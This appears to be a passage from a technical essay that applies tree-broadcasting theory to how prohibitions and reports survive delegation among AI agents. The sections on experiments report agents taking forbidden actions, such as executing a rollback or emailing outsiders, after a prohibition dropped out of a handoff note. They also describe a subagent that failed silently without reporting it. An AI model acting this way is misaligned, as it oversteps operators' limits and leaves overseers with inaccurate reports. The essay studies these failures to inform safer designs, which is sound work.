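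The second half, that nothing faster works, remains a conjecture. The tree gives a plausible reason for it. Sly found that for q ≥ 5, just below the threshold, a small amount of initial information dies out but a large amount sustains itself. On a tree, belief propagation starts with a large amount because the leaves' values are known. In the network it has to start from nothing, and the small accidental hints it picks up die out. An algorithm that began with a good guess for many nodes could improve on that guess, but nobody knows a fast way to find one.

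### The evidence from low-degree polynomials

Much of the evidence for gaps of this kind comes from studying low-degree polynomials, in which each term depends on only a few observations. Many fast methods are close to such polynomials, including counting small patterns in a network and running a fixed number of rounds of message passing. If every polynomial of degree up to somewhat more than log N fails, where N is the number of observations, researchers therefore take this as a sign that the problem is computationally hard. This heuristic's predictions generally agree with those of statistical physics, including for block models with many groups.

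Broadcasting on trees is a good test of the heuristic because an efficient optimal algorithm is known. In *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials*, Koehler and Mossel studied channels with λ = 0, such as the three-value example from the section on messages with many values. In that example, two steps along a single line of descent erase everything. A set of leaves can therefore say something about the root only if every node below the root on the paths to them branches, which takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves at depth n. At depth 10, any set of fewer than 512 leaves is independent of the root. A polynomial whose terms each use fewer leaves than that has no correlation with the root at all. (The bound printed in the paper is 2ⁿ, which is too large by a factor of two. At depth 2, two leaves with the same parent already carry some information about the root.)

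But the level-by-level method from the earlier section still recovers the root if each node has enough children, even when random values replace a small share of the leaves. Koehler and Mossel also hid the shape of the tree and gave the algorithm several broadcasts whose roots were all biased towards the same unknown value. Polynomials of degree Nᶜ, for some small constant c, still failed, while an efficient algorithm found both the tree and the value. Like the method for evolutionary trees, this algorithm finds siblings by comparing pairs of leaves, estimates their parents and repeats. It needs only a power of log N broadcasts, so short sequences can be enough to find a tree when messages have many possible values, even if dλ² is far below 1.

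Common learning methods can fail in the same way as polynomials. Researchers believe that kernel ridge regression, a standard method for learning a function from examples, often learns roughly a low-degree polynomial. Koehler and Mossel proved that a popular version of it needs a number of examples exponential in a power of N when λ = 0. They also trained it on 2,000 examples of a tree with ten children per node and depth 3. It did no better than a constant guess until λ reached about 0.1, whereas the level-by-level rule worked at every λ they tried. The Kesten–Stigum value for ten children is higher, at λ = 0.316, and they suspect that the difference between 0.1 and 0.316 comes from the shallow tree.

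These results left open the case where λ is not zero. Huang and Mossel's *Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2024) proves a logarithmic bound for every process with dλ² < 1, but this is just short of the degree at which a problem counts as hard under the heuristic. Their later *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* raises the bound to a power of N, which exceeds that degree. Belief propagation solves the problem in linear time, even though the usual reading of the heuristic implies that it is intractable. The paper therefore presents broadcasting on trees as a counterexample to the idea that the failure of low-degree polynomials proves hardness.

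The counterexample weakens the case for the conjecture about networks but does not refute it. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of the method, notes that the tree problem has a different structure from the problems for which a precise conjecture exists, and that nobody has formulated such a conjecture for recovering a hidden value. It also notes that dλ² = 1 remains the true limit when the observer reads the leaves through strong noise. Detecting groups is more like that case than like reading exact leaves, because the observer starts with no reliable labels. The polynomial results therefore support the physicists' prediction for five or more groups, but an efficient algorithm below the threshold is still logically possible.

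Belief propagation avoids the polynomial bound because it runs one round of messages per level of the tree, and each round multiplies the degree of the polynomial needed to imitate it. Huang and Mossel apply the same reasoning to neural networks. If each unit applies a polynomial of bounded degree, then below the threshold a network needs a number of layers proportional to the depth of the tree for its output to correlate with the root. They have no proof for the units that most networks use.

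### When a deeper graph network pays

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network by passing messages along the links, and each added layer gives each node information from one step further away. In practice, deep versions often do worse than shallow ones. Baranwal (2026), in *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs*, studies how much each layer helps in a block model with two groups, where every node also has a noisy feature that carries some information about its group. Because these features always allow classification better than chance, the threshold determines only how much the layers add.

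The rule he analyses adds up the evidence from all nodes within ℓ steps, scaling down the evidence from distance k by a factor of about λᵏ. Together, the nodes at distance k contribute a signal of order (dλ²)ᵏ and random noise of order (dλ²) to the power k/2. When dλ² < 1, both shrink with distance, and he proves that all the layers beyond the first ℓ together change the error by at most a constant times (dλ²) to the power (ℓ + 1)/3. When dλ² > 1, the signal outgrows the noise, and the squared signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of dλ² with each layer.

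His simulations use an average of three links per node. The table gives the share of nodes misclassified and the error of exact belief propagation on the same trees.

| dλ² | Own feature only | Fixed rule at its best depth | Fixed rule at depth 6 | Belief propagation at depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 27.4% | 22.2% (depth 2) | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| 2.25 | 27.4% | 7.0% (depth 4) | 7.5% | 4.9% |

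The fixed rule gets slightly worse beyond its best depth because it treats related nodes as independent evidence. Belief propagation accounts for the shared ancestry, so more depth never increases its error. No rule can reach zero error, since about 5% of the nodes have no links and can be classified only from their own feature. The fixed rule's error on simulated networks of 20,000 nodes matched its error on the trees to within 0.2 percentage points.

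The proofs guarantee much less than the simulations show. Above the threshold, the error bound is informative only if dλ² exceeds 17, which requires more than 17 links per node on average. The theorems also assume weights set by a formula, so they do not directly cover trained networks. Near the threshold, the regimes above and below it look alike at practical depths. With dλ² at 0.95, 1 and 1.05, the fixed rule's error reached a minimum of 19% to 20% after two or three layers, then rose almost identically up to depth 8.

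## How far delegation among AI agents resembles the model

An AI agent that delegates writes a brief for a subagent, which may write briefs for others. Instructions therefore spread down a tree, as the bit does in the broadcast model. We can apply the threshold to such a system only if we identify the bit, estimate the noise on each handoff and check that the noise behaves roughly as the model assumes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 do parts of this, but none does all of it.

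### From briefs to bits

The bit should be a single yes/no feature of the instruction that an outsider can check. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how agents lose track of limits, contains a good example. An operator asks an agent to inspect a failed software release and plan a rollback to the earlier version, but forbids it to carry out the rollback. The log of tool calls shows whether the agent obeyed. In one pair of test runs, the agent took the same first two steps, and the runs diverged only after the prohibition had dropped out of the notes the agent was using in one of them.

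| In the model | In a hierarchy of agents |
|---|---|
| Root bit | Whether the operator's instruction forbids the rollback |
| A node's bit | Whether that agent treats the rollback as forbidden |
| Edge | A parent writes a brief and a child reads it |
| Flip | The child treats the rollback as allowed when its parent treats it as forbidden, or the reverse |
| Branching number d | How many subagents each agent briefs |
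| Depth n | How many briefs lie between the top agent and an agent that does the work |
| Leaves | Agents that brief nobody else |
| Observer | Anyone who sees only what the lowest agents do |

A brief usually carries many such features. Each is broadcast separately, with its own noise, so a handoff has no single reliability. An agent that never gets near the live system provides no evidence about the prohibition, so the observer has to treat it as a missing leaf.

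The model applies only to information the top agent had at the start. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents in which each agent left notes for the next. When a rule took several turns to work out, the early agents left out the observations that would have revealed it, because they did not yet know these mattered. The model does not include this kind of loss, because its root holds the bit from the beginning.

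### How to estimate λ

To measure λ, we write two versions of the instruction that differ only in the bit, such as "do not execute the rollback" and "you may execute the rollback". A parent agent gets one of them at random, inside a realistic task, and briefs a child that sees only the brief. We then ask the child whether the rollback is allowed, or give it the opportunity and watch what it does. This gives two error rates:

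- p is the share of children that treat the rollback as allowed although the parent's instruction forbids it.
- q is the share that treat it as forbidden although the parent's instruction allows it.

For any message with two values, λ = 1 − p − q, where p and q are the rates at which each value is changed to the other. If both rates are about 10%, 400 runs of each version are enough to estimate λ to within about 0.04.

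Estimating λ requires measuring q as well as p. If an agent refuses destructive operations whatever its brief says, then p is 0, q is 1 and λ is 0. The agent is safe, but an observer can learn nothing from its behaviour about what the operator wanted. Most of the experiments below measure only p, so they show only that λ is at most 1 − p, since q cannot be negative.

Two further tests check the model itself. If handoffs err independently and at the same rate, a chain of k handoffs has reliability λᵏ, so the logarithm of the measured reliability should fall linearly with k. We can test for shared errors by giving several children the same brief. Suppose each child errs 10% of the time and two siblings err together 5% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If we split the error into a common part and an individual part, as in the section on shared errors, the brief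 is misleading 5.3% of the time and each child independently misreads it 5.3% of the time.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, propose a similar calibration for messages that travel up a tree and are combined by majority vote. They treat each message as a bit whose reliability, γ = 1 − 2ε, depends on the message's length, and suggest estimating γ by encoding a known bit in a message and then decoding it. A second parameter, ρ, is the correlation between the errors of two agents that report to the same node. Their theory has a threshold of the same kind as Kesten–Stigum, but they tested the theory only in synthetic simulations, not with language models.

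The result also depends on what counts as holding the bit. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 64 fixed handoff notes to agents that had to choose an action. Most of the notes weakened a rule against acting before an approval arrived. The agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs, but in only 1.6% when their prompt also told them to check for visible authorisation. For the same notes, 1 − p is therefore 0.15 or 0.98, depending on the prompt. The reliability λ describes the brief together with its reader and everything else the reader knows.

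### What a handoff loses

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) comes closest to measuring λ. Zeng built briefs from twelve invented facts each, including deadlines, quantities and prohibitions, and passed them through six language-model agents in a row. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to restate the whole brief. A strong model then answered twelve questions from the final message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

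With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in every message format. When the prompt asked agents to keep every fact and leave names and numbers unchanged, none of 1,200 facts disappeared. Giving each agent some analysis to do before passing on the brief changed the results by at most 1.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts after six hops. These agents only had to repeat everything. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and attributes the difference to stages that transform the content instead of copying it.

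Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave their agents more freedom. They passed a 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of 26 tracked details (34%) survived. About two-thirds of the details had disappeared by the 20th call, and the rest were nearly stable. A constant rate of loss with the same final result would have left 81% after 20 calls. The rate of loss therefore depended on the kind of detail. The name of the city always survived, whereas hedges had a half-life of one call.

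The only experiment on an actual tree is a University of Minnesota student project, *A Study on Information Transmission and Transformation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Froemming-Aldanondo, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025). It sent tasks through random trees of 80 GPT-4.1 agents, eight levels deep, with up to three children per node. These trees grow by a factor of about 1.5 per level, which makes the critical λ about 0.82. In a separate test with problem-solving tasks, all 80 answers were correct when agents reworded the message. When agents explained it instead, 38 answers were correct, 3 were wrong and 39 lacked the information needed for a solution.

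*AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined 292 programs that an orchestrating agent built with the help of a coding subagent. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator knew a required detail but never sent it to the subagent. The true rate of loss is higher, because a detail sent after the subagent had written the code was not counted as missing. The losses were concentrated in compliance review, where affected programs scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

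*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in enterprise agent systems, followed a manager's request through a series of documents. At the first handoff, 137 of 146 summaries omitted the manager's expression of uncertainty. At each handoff, the scope of the request drifted in at most 3.3% of cases.

Sun and colleagues measured more directly whether prohibitions survive a handoff. In each of 1,296 test episodes, one model call correctly found that an approval was missing, another wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action. When the note stated the restriction in full, no agent took the forbidden action. When the prompt led the writer to leave the unresolved approval to the next agent, 60.8% of agents took it. The test conditions were deliberately unfavourable. Despite its name, the multihop compression condition does not measure loss per hop, because a single model call wrote all of its stages.

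The table converts some of these losses into upper limits on λ.

| What the handoff carried | Share lost | λ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, strong relay asked to keep everything (Zeng) | None of 1,200 in six hops | 1.00 |
| A fact, small relay with the same prompt (Zeng) | 3.8% at the first hop, about 3.2% at each later one | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| The scope of a request (*EAIR*) | Up to 3.3% | 0.97 |
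| All the details that a coder needed (*AppSci-Bench*) | At least 9.9% of builds | 0.90 |
| A missing approval, left for the next agent to settle (Sun and colleagues) | 60.8% | 0.39 |
| A manager's expression of doubt (*EAIR*) | 93.8% | 0.06 |

The values in the table vary so widely that any single figure for the reliability of delegation is misleading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the danger of long chains by assuming a loss of 3% per agent, which compounds to 14% after five agents and 26% after ten. The table contains values both far above and far below 3%.

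Two other experiments show drift but don't give an error rate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turned technical reports into advertising copy in three hops, and GPT-5 rated the change of meaning as medium to high for all five products. Some of this drift is intended, since advertising copy is supposed to differ from a technical report. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that text degraded more as a chain of translations grew longer, but the example it prints comes from an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024.

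### Do agents err independently?

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

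Some pairs of models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better models may not make the independence assumption any safer.

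All three studies compare different models answering exam-like questions. In a hierarchy, subagents often run on the same model, and the error that matters is misreading a brief. Copies of one model probably share more errors than different models do, although nobody has shown this for misread briefs.

Some of the sharing comes from the software rather than the model. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes orchestration rules that give parallel subagents of the same type one prompt template with different items filled in. If the template omits the prohibition, none of those subagents receives it. This corresponds to the case where all the children receive the same bad copy, which leaves the threshold unchanged but limits the accuracy.

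### Is the noise equal on every edge and symmetric?

Noise differs between models as well as between kinds of content. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored the reliability of delegation at 0.86 and 0.85 for the two strongest models it tested, 0.70 and 0.58 for two others, and 0.42 to 0.45 for a group of fast models. These scores rate delegation as a whole in one framework, so they are not estimates of λ, but they suggest that a hierarchy with cheaper models at some levels has noisier edges there. The proof of impossibility extends to this case, because each level multiplies the divergence J by at most d times that level's λ². On a binary tree whose levels alternate between λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, each pair of levels multiplies J by at most about 0.90, so the bit is lost at great depth even though half the levels copy it accurately.

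Errors also run mostly in one direction. In the student experiment, 39 of the 42 failures were missing information and 3 were wrong answers. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found a related asymmetry within single long conversations. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this pattern, and Gemma 4 31B did not. The rules concerned formatting, so the result may not carry over to more important prohibitions.

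If errors only remove instructions, the relevant threshold is dλ > 1 rather than dλ² > 1. The difference is large for the noisiest rows of the table. At λ = 0.39, each node would need at least seven children if errors were symmetric, but only three if they were all omissions. At λ = 0.06, it would need about 260 children with symmetric errors and 17 with omissions.

Instructions can also be altered or sent to the wrong agent. In a recorded *EAIR* run, two successive documents kept the requirement for an approval, but the final document stated that the approval existed. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) asked 27 models to write the prompts for a team of agents with different roles. The models left out two nearly identical fragments in 7.6% and 9.6% of cases, and sent them to a role that should not have had them in 23.7% and 26.6%. These are the nearest published figures to a p and a q for the same instruction.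 They cannot simply be subtracted from 1, because the task was to decide which child should receive a message, not to copy one message to all.

An agent's output can also reflect its defaults rather than the message it received. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models on rules that an agent had to remember after its software compressed a long conversation into a summary. Violations of a rule against emailing outsiders rose by 62 percentage points after compression. Rules that matched what the models already refuse to do, such as not leaking secret keys, mostly held. This second result is weak evidence of a reliable channel, because an agent that would refuse anyway carries little information about the instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara found a similar pull toward a default: ten texts that ranged from very tentative to very assertive all ended close to the same moderate level of confidence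 after 100 hops. In the two-value model, the probability of a +1 at the end of a long chain with error rates p and q likewise approaches q/(p + q), whatever the root's value was.

### Do errors persist?

In the broadcast model, a wrong bit is copied onward like a right one. Zeng tested whether the small relay model treats false facts the same way. After three hops, he replaced one person's name in the message with a false one and let the chain continue for three more. The false name survived in 83% to 100% of these chains, depending on the format, about as often as the true name did in unaltered chains (86% to 100%). The change did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

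The model is too generous in another respect. With symmetric flips, a second error can cancel the first by accident, but an agent that has lost a prohibition cannot recover it by losing more of the brief. Corrections come from outside the brief, as in the experiment where the agents checked for authorisation. An agent's own reluctance to do something destructive may also restore safe behaviour, but not the message.

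### Does an agent see only its parent's message?

Some systems come close to this assumption. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into computer-checkable form. Its subagents cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files that the orchestrator gives them. But the files are a second channel, because the subagents' results go back into a shared project. Under the *MS-Eval* rules, subagents also inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions. A subagent can learn of the prohibition from a project file even if its brief omits it, and permissions that block the rollback enforce the prohibition even if the subagent never learns of it.

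Other arrangements depart further from a tree. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation, but a "fork" inherits all of it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The software also supports teams of agents that message one another and share a list of tasks. Such a team resembles the networks in which nodes receive signals from several parents.

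Reports going up the hierarchy can also be unreliable. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied orchestrators that send subagents to search the web. In one case, a subagent could not open a page and did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending it the same request. In another, the orchestrator doubted its specialised subagent, which was the right kind of source, and relied on its own recollection instead. Prompts that told subagents to report failed retrievals helped only a little. The reporting reliability γ is therefore below 1 in some systems, but these examples are not enough to estimate it.

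### How wide and deep are real hierarchies?

Documented systems can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists 100 subagents for the model Kimi K2.5 and 300 for its successor K2.6. Claude Code can run scripted workflows with dozens to hundreds of agents, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. These totals don't determine how many levels the tree has. With 84 subagents, for example, one agent could brief all of them directly, or each agent could brief four others over three levels.

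Delegation can end without a fixed depth limit. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long contexts, guarantees this by requiring each agent in a nested chain to delegate strictly less than its own task. Its read-only exploration agents cannot delegate at all. As tasks narrow, a given prohibition also stops being relevant to some branches, so the number of leaves that carry information about it can be much smaller than the number of agents.

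Real delegation trees are also irregular. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded more than 1.5 million interactions among groups of 8 to 512 agents, with all agents in a test running on the same model. The number of events that followed a single delegation had a heavy-tailed distribution, with many small cascades and a few very large ones. The fitted exponents were between 2 and 3, so the mean is finite, but the variance would be infinite if group size did not cap the cascades. The average fan-out is therefore a poor description of such a system. The branching number describes infinite trees and is hard to define for one that ends after a few levels.

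### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have estimated λ for a yes/no instruction by testing both values of the bit between agents that also do real work. Zeng's chains come closest for faithful copying, but they have one child per node and record only whether a fact survives. Four other quantities are missing:

- **Error correlation between siblings.** Nobody has reported how often copies of one model misread the same brief together, or how much of the error arises when the parent writes the brief and how much when the child reads it.
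- **Errors across a whole level.** These matter most in deep trees, and a measurement would need many runs of a hierarchy with several levels.
- **The reliability of reports.** The evidence for γ consists of individual cases and simulations.
- **The shape of hierarchies in everyday use.** The published totals show how many agents a system can run, and Venkatesh and Cui used benchmark tasks. How many levels an instruction typically crosses in deployed systems, and how many of the agents at the bottom could act on it, is unknown.

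## What follows for AI hierarchies that fan out and aggregate

The Kesten–Stigum threshold concerns the information the leaves carry jointly. After n briefs, a single subagent's copy of an instruction has reliability λⁿ whether the tree is above or below the threshold, and extra siblings don't improve it. The theorem therefore helps a hierarchy of agents only where many leaves act on the same bit and someone combines what they did.

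Suppose the instruction is to plan a rollback without executing it. If many workers each draft a response to the same failed release, the hierarchy can return the majority version, which overrides the workers who misread their briefs. If each worker instead looks after a different server, the hierarchy can't take a vote, and every worker whose bit has flipped from "plan" to "execute" rolls back its own server.

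### Three levels of five

Suppose each agent briefs five others over three levels, which gives 125 workers, and each brief flips the bit with probability 0.1. A worker's copy has passed through three briefs, so its reliability is 0.8³ = 0.512 and the copy is correct 75.6% of the time. On average, about 30 of the 125 workers hold the reversed instruction.

Now let every node report the majority of its five incoming verdicts. For five votes with bias x, the bias of the majority is

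f(x) = (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8.

If reports arrive intact, the top verdict is right 98.9% of the time, as in the section on shared errors. If reports flip as often as briefs do, each level replaces the verdict's bias u with f(0.64u), so the bias falls from 1 to 0.913, then 0.872, then 0.849, and the top verdict is right 92.5% of the time.

The top agent already knows what it asked for, so it learns nothing about its own instruction from the verdict. The 98.9% matters when the hierarchy returns the majority's version of the work, or when an auditor who never saw the instruction has to infer it from the lowest layer. If every worker must respect a prohibition, all 155 briefs in the tree need to be accurate, which has a probability of about one in 12 million. For all 125 workers to hold the prohibition 99% of the time, each brief could fail only about once in 15,000. A permission setting that blocks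 the prohibited command is a better safeguard in that case.

The table gives the accuracy of recursive majority with five children per node and intact reports. The critical flip probability is 0.276 for the best possible method and 0.233 for recursive majority.

| Flip probability | One worker, three levels down | Top verdict, 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | Very deep tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
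| 0.10 | 75.6% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.20 | 60.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 88.1% | 85.0% |
| 0.25 | 56.3% | 83.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 53.2% | 74.1% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 50% |

At three levels, accuracy falls gradually as the noise crosses either critical value. At a noise of 0.30, where a very deep tree would lose the bit entirely, the verdict is still right two times in three. At 0.20, below both critical values, it is wrong more than one time in ten, which may be unacceptable. For a hierarchy of two to four levels, the actual accuracy is a better guide than the threshold, which mainly indicates how much accuracy is lost by adding levels. Going from two levels to four loses 3 points of accuracy at 0.20 and 11 points at 0.30.

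### Workers with evidence of their own

In many multi-agent systems, the workers all work on a question and return answers that may be wrong, rather than only receiving a bit. Liu and colleagues' theory covers this case. The correct answer Y is +1 or −1, and each worker is right with probability (1 + μ₀)/2, where μ₀ is its bias. Votes travel up the tree, and no instructions travel down. Each node takes the majority of d reports, each of which arrives with reliability γ.

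Workers that run on the same model may also fail together. In the theory, with probability ρ all d reports at a node are copies of a single vote, and otherwise they are independent. This ρ is the error correlation mentioned in the previous section, and a designer can estimate it from logs. One level of the tree replaces a bias

u by ργu + (1 − ρ)f(γu).

For weak votes, each level multiplies the bias by

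α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)f′(0)),

where f′(0) is the slope of the majority curve at zero, 1.5 for three reports and 1.875 for five.

If α is at most 1, the bias shrinks to zero as the tree gets deeper, however good the workers are. If α exceeds 1, the bias settles at the same positive value for any workers that are better than chance. As with recursive majority, this is because the curve flattens as votes get stronger, so no level can multiply the bias by more than α.

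With five reports per node, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, α is 1.53 and a very deep tree's verdict is right 98.6% of the time. Getting close to that accuracy can take many workers. If each worker is right 55% of the time, the recursion gives an accuracy of 67% after three levels, with 125 workers, and 96% after seven levels, with 78,125 workers.

Liu and colleagues checked the recursion by simulating trees with five reports per node, γ = 0.6 and workers that are right 52.5% of the time. They varied ρ from 0 to 0.8 at depths 10 and 30, with 50,000 samples per point, and the simulated bias matched the formula closely. For these values α falls to 1 at ρ ≈ 0.24, so moderate shared failure is enough to turn amplification into collapse. The simulation shares all the theory's assumptions, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether agents behave this way.

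The paper compares the Kesten–Stigum threshold, which limits every method of reading the leaves, with its own condition, α > 1, which applies only to majority voting with one-bit reports. If workers have independent evidence and one reader sees all their votes intact, there is no threshold, because with enough workers, any accuracy above 50% is sufficient to determine the answer. The two conditions are still related, because Liu and colleagues prove that f′(0) is at most √d. This means α can exceed 1 only if dγ² does, which is the Kesten–Stigum condition applied to the reports.

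For an instruction that travels down and comes back up, γ in the recursion becomes λγ. This extends the theory, which has no downward noise. Shared failure does more damage here than in the section on shared errors, where siblings received one common copy of a brief and the threshold did not change. In that model, the verdicts of the five subtrees are still independent given the common copy, so a majority vote can correct errors among them. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the verdicts become identical, so a majority vote cannot correct them.

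A weakness of the theory is its assumption that siblings fail together but each group of siblings fails independently of the others. Suppose workers are right 60% of the time, ρ is 0.2 and reports are perfect. The formula then predicts that a very deep tree is always right. Now suppose instead that one shared failure covers the whole tree, so that all workers cast the same vote with probability 0.2. The pairwise correlation is the same, but the verdict is right at most 92% of the time. The second assumption seems more realistic when every agent runs on the same model and reads the same misleading document.

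### Why build a tree at all

A tree gives no more information than a star, in which all workers report directly to one agent. Liu and colleagues prove that a reader who sees every worker's message can do at least as well as any hierarchy that condenses the messages on the way up. With 25 independent workers and γ = 0.9, a star multiplies a weak bias by about 3.6. A two-level tree with groups of five multiplies it by about 2.8, because each report crosses an extra noisy step and each group rounds its result to one bit.

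In a star, the number of workers is limited by the central agent's context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. An agent with a window of W tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) can read at most W/m reports of m tokens each. For example, a window of 200,000 tokens and reports of 2,000 tokens allow 100 workers. Once the window is full, a larger budget can make each worker stronger but cannot add workers unless the reports get shorter. In a tree, the limit applies separately at each node, so the tree can keep growing as long as α is above 1.

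The tree also has to compete with a single agent that spends the whole budget on its own reasoning. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's bias grows like its budget to the power β, as long as the bias is small. In a tree, the bias grows like the number of workers to the power

s = ln α / ln d.

At large budgets, the tree outperforms a single agent only if s > β, and s is at most 1/2. In the example with α = 1.53, s is 0.26. If β is 0.3, the single agent does better. If β is 0.2, the tree does slightly better. With 200-token messages, the paper's formula gives each worker about 1,560 tokens of reasoning, and each tenfold increase in the budget raises the tree's lead by about 16%. The lead stops growing when the tree approaches its limiting accuracy.

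### Teams and single agents in practice

As evidence from real systems, Liu and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent team, a final step joined the members' outputs without comparing them. In the centralized team, an orchestrator directed the members and checked their work. Members of the decentralized team debated with one another, and the hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between members. The experiment covered 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All configurations used the same tools and prompts, and each team member got fewer steps so that teams and single agents had the same maximum total.

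| Benchmark | Score of one agent | Best reported change for a team | Worst reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a game | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%. The change depended mostly on whether the task could be split into parts. For a merger, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third estimated the operational impact. In the planning game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its budget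 on messages.

Liu and colleagues think these results fit three of their predictions. Kim and colleagues found that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%, which resembles saturation. But decentralized teams gained a little on workplace tasks, where a single agent scored 63%, and centralized teams lost on terminal tasks, where it scored 34%. Coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, ranged from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid teams, which fits the idea that messages use up context.

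The third prediction is that errors cascade. Based on token traces, independent teams amplified errors an estimated 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. But measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the trace estimate did not significantly predict performance once the regression included the other coordination measures. The independent teams also did not vote, so their errors are weak evidence about trees that aggregate by majority vote.

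The experiment cannot test the threshold because its regression covers only one to four agents, which is a single level of reporting, and a gain per level shows up clearly only over several levels. It does support the weaker claim that a team's value depends on the task and that coordination adds a lot of overhead. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences on them may be noise.

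Systems that take the same number of steps can still use different amounts of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team, all given the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. The comparison covers four models and two sets of questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average and the best team, a debate, 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

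Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that the agents read. The single agent stayed ahead of a team that worked in sequence when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the team did better at 70%. Adding many irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. They conclude that a team helps when one line of reasoning has trouble separating relevant from misleading information, and that long text alone is not enough. Their tests involved no tools, so they did not cover the kind of parallel search that helped on the financial tasks.

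### Delegation without new evidence

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a general explanation for the single agent's advantage. It models a team as a network of decision makers without loops. All agents see some common evidence, such as the user's request, and particular agents may receive additional evidence, such as a tool's output. The paper proves that the network's expected loss is never lower than that of one ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence. If all agents share the same evidence and the final message is limited in length, the best possible team does exactly as well as two agents, one that writes the best summary within the limit and one that acts on it.

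The proof applies the same data-processing argument to the whole team. For a chain of handoffs, if logarithmic loss scores the final probabilities, the total loss is the sum of the information lost at each handoff.

The theorem assumes a decision maker who draws every valid conclusion from what it reads. A language model does not, so a team may outperform one agent because it reasons more or because each member reads a shorter text, as in Tran and Kiela's experiment with damaged text. The theorem does show that passing the same request through more roles cannot add information about what the user wanted.

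Ao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1-mini alone answered 90.7% correctly. In relays where later agents saw only the previous agent's message, accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeng cited this drop as a contrast to his own faithful relays. The relay prompts explain part of the drop. In the three-agent version, the first agent had to analyse the question in two or three paragraphs without answering it, so the second agent may never have learned what the options were.

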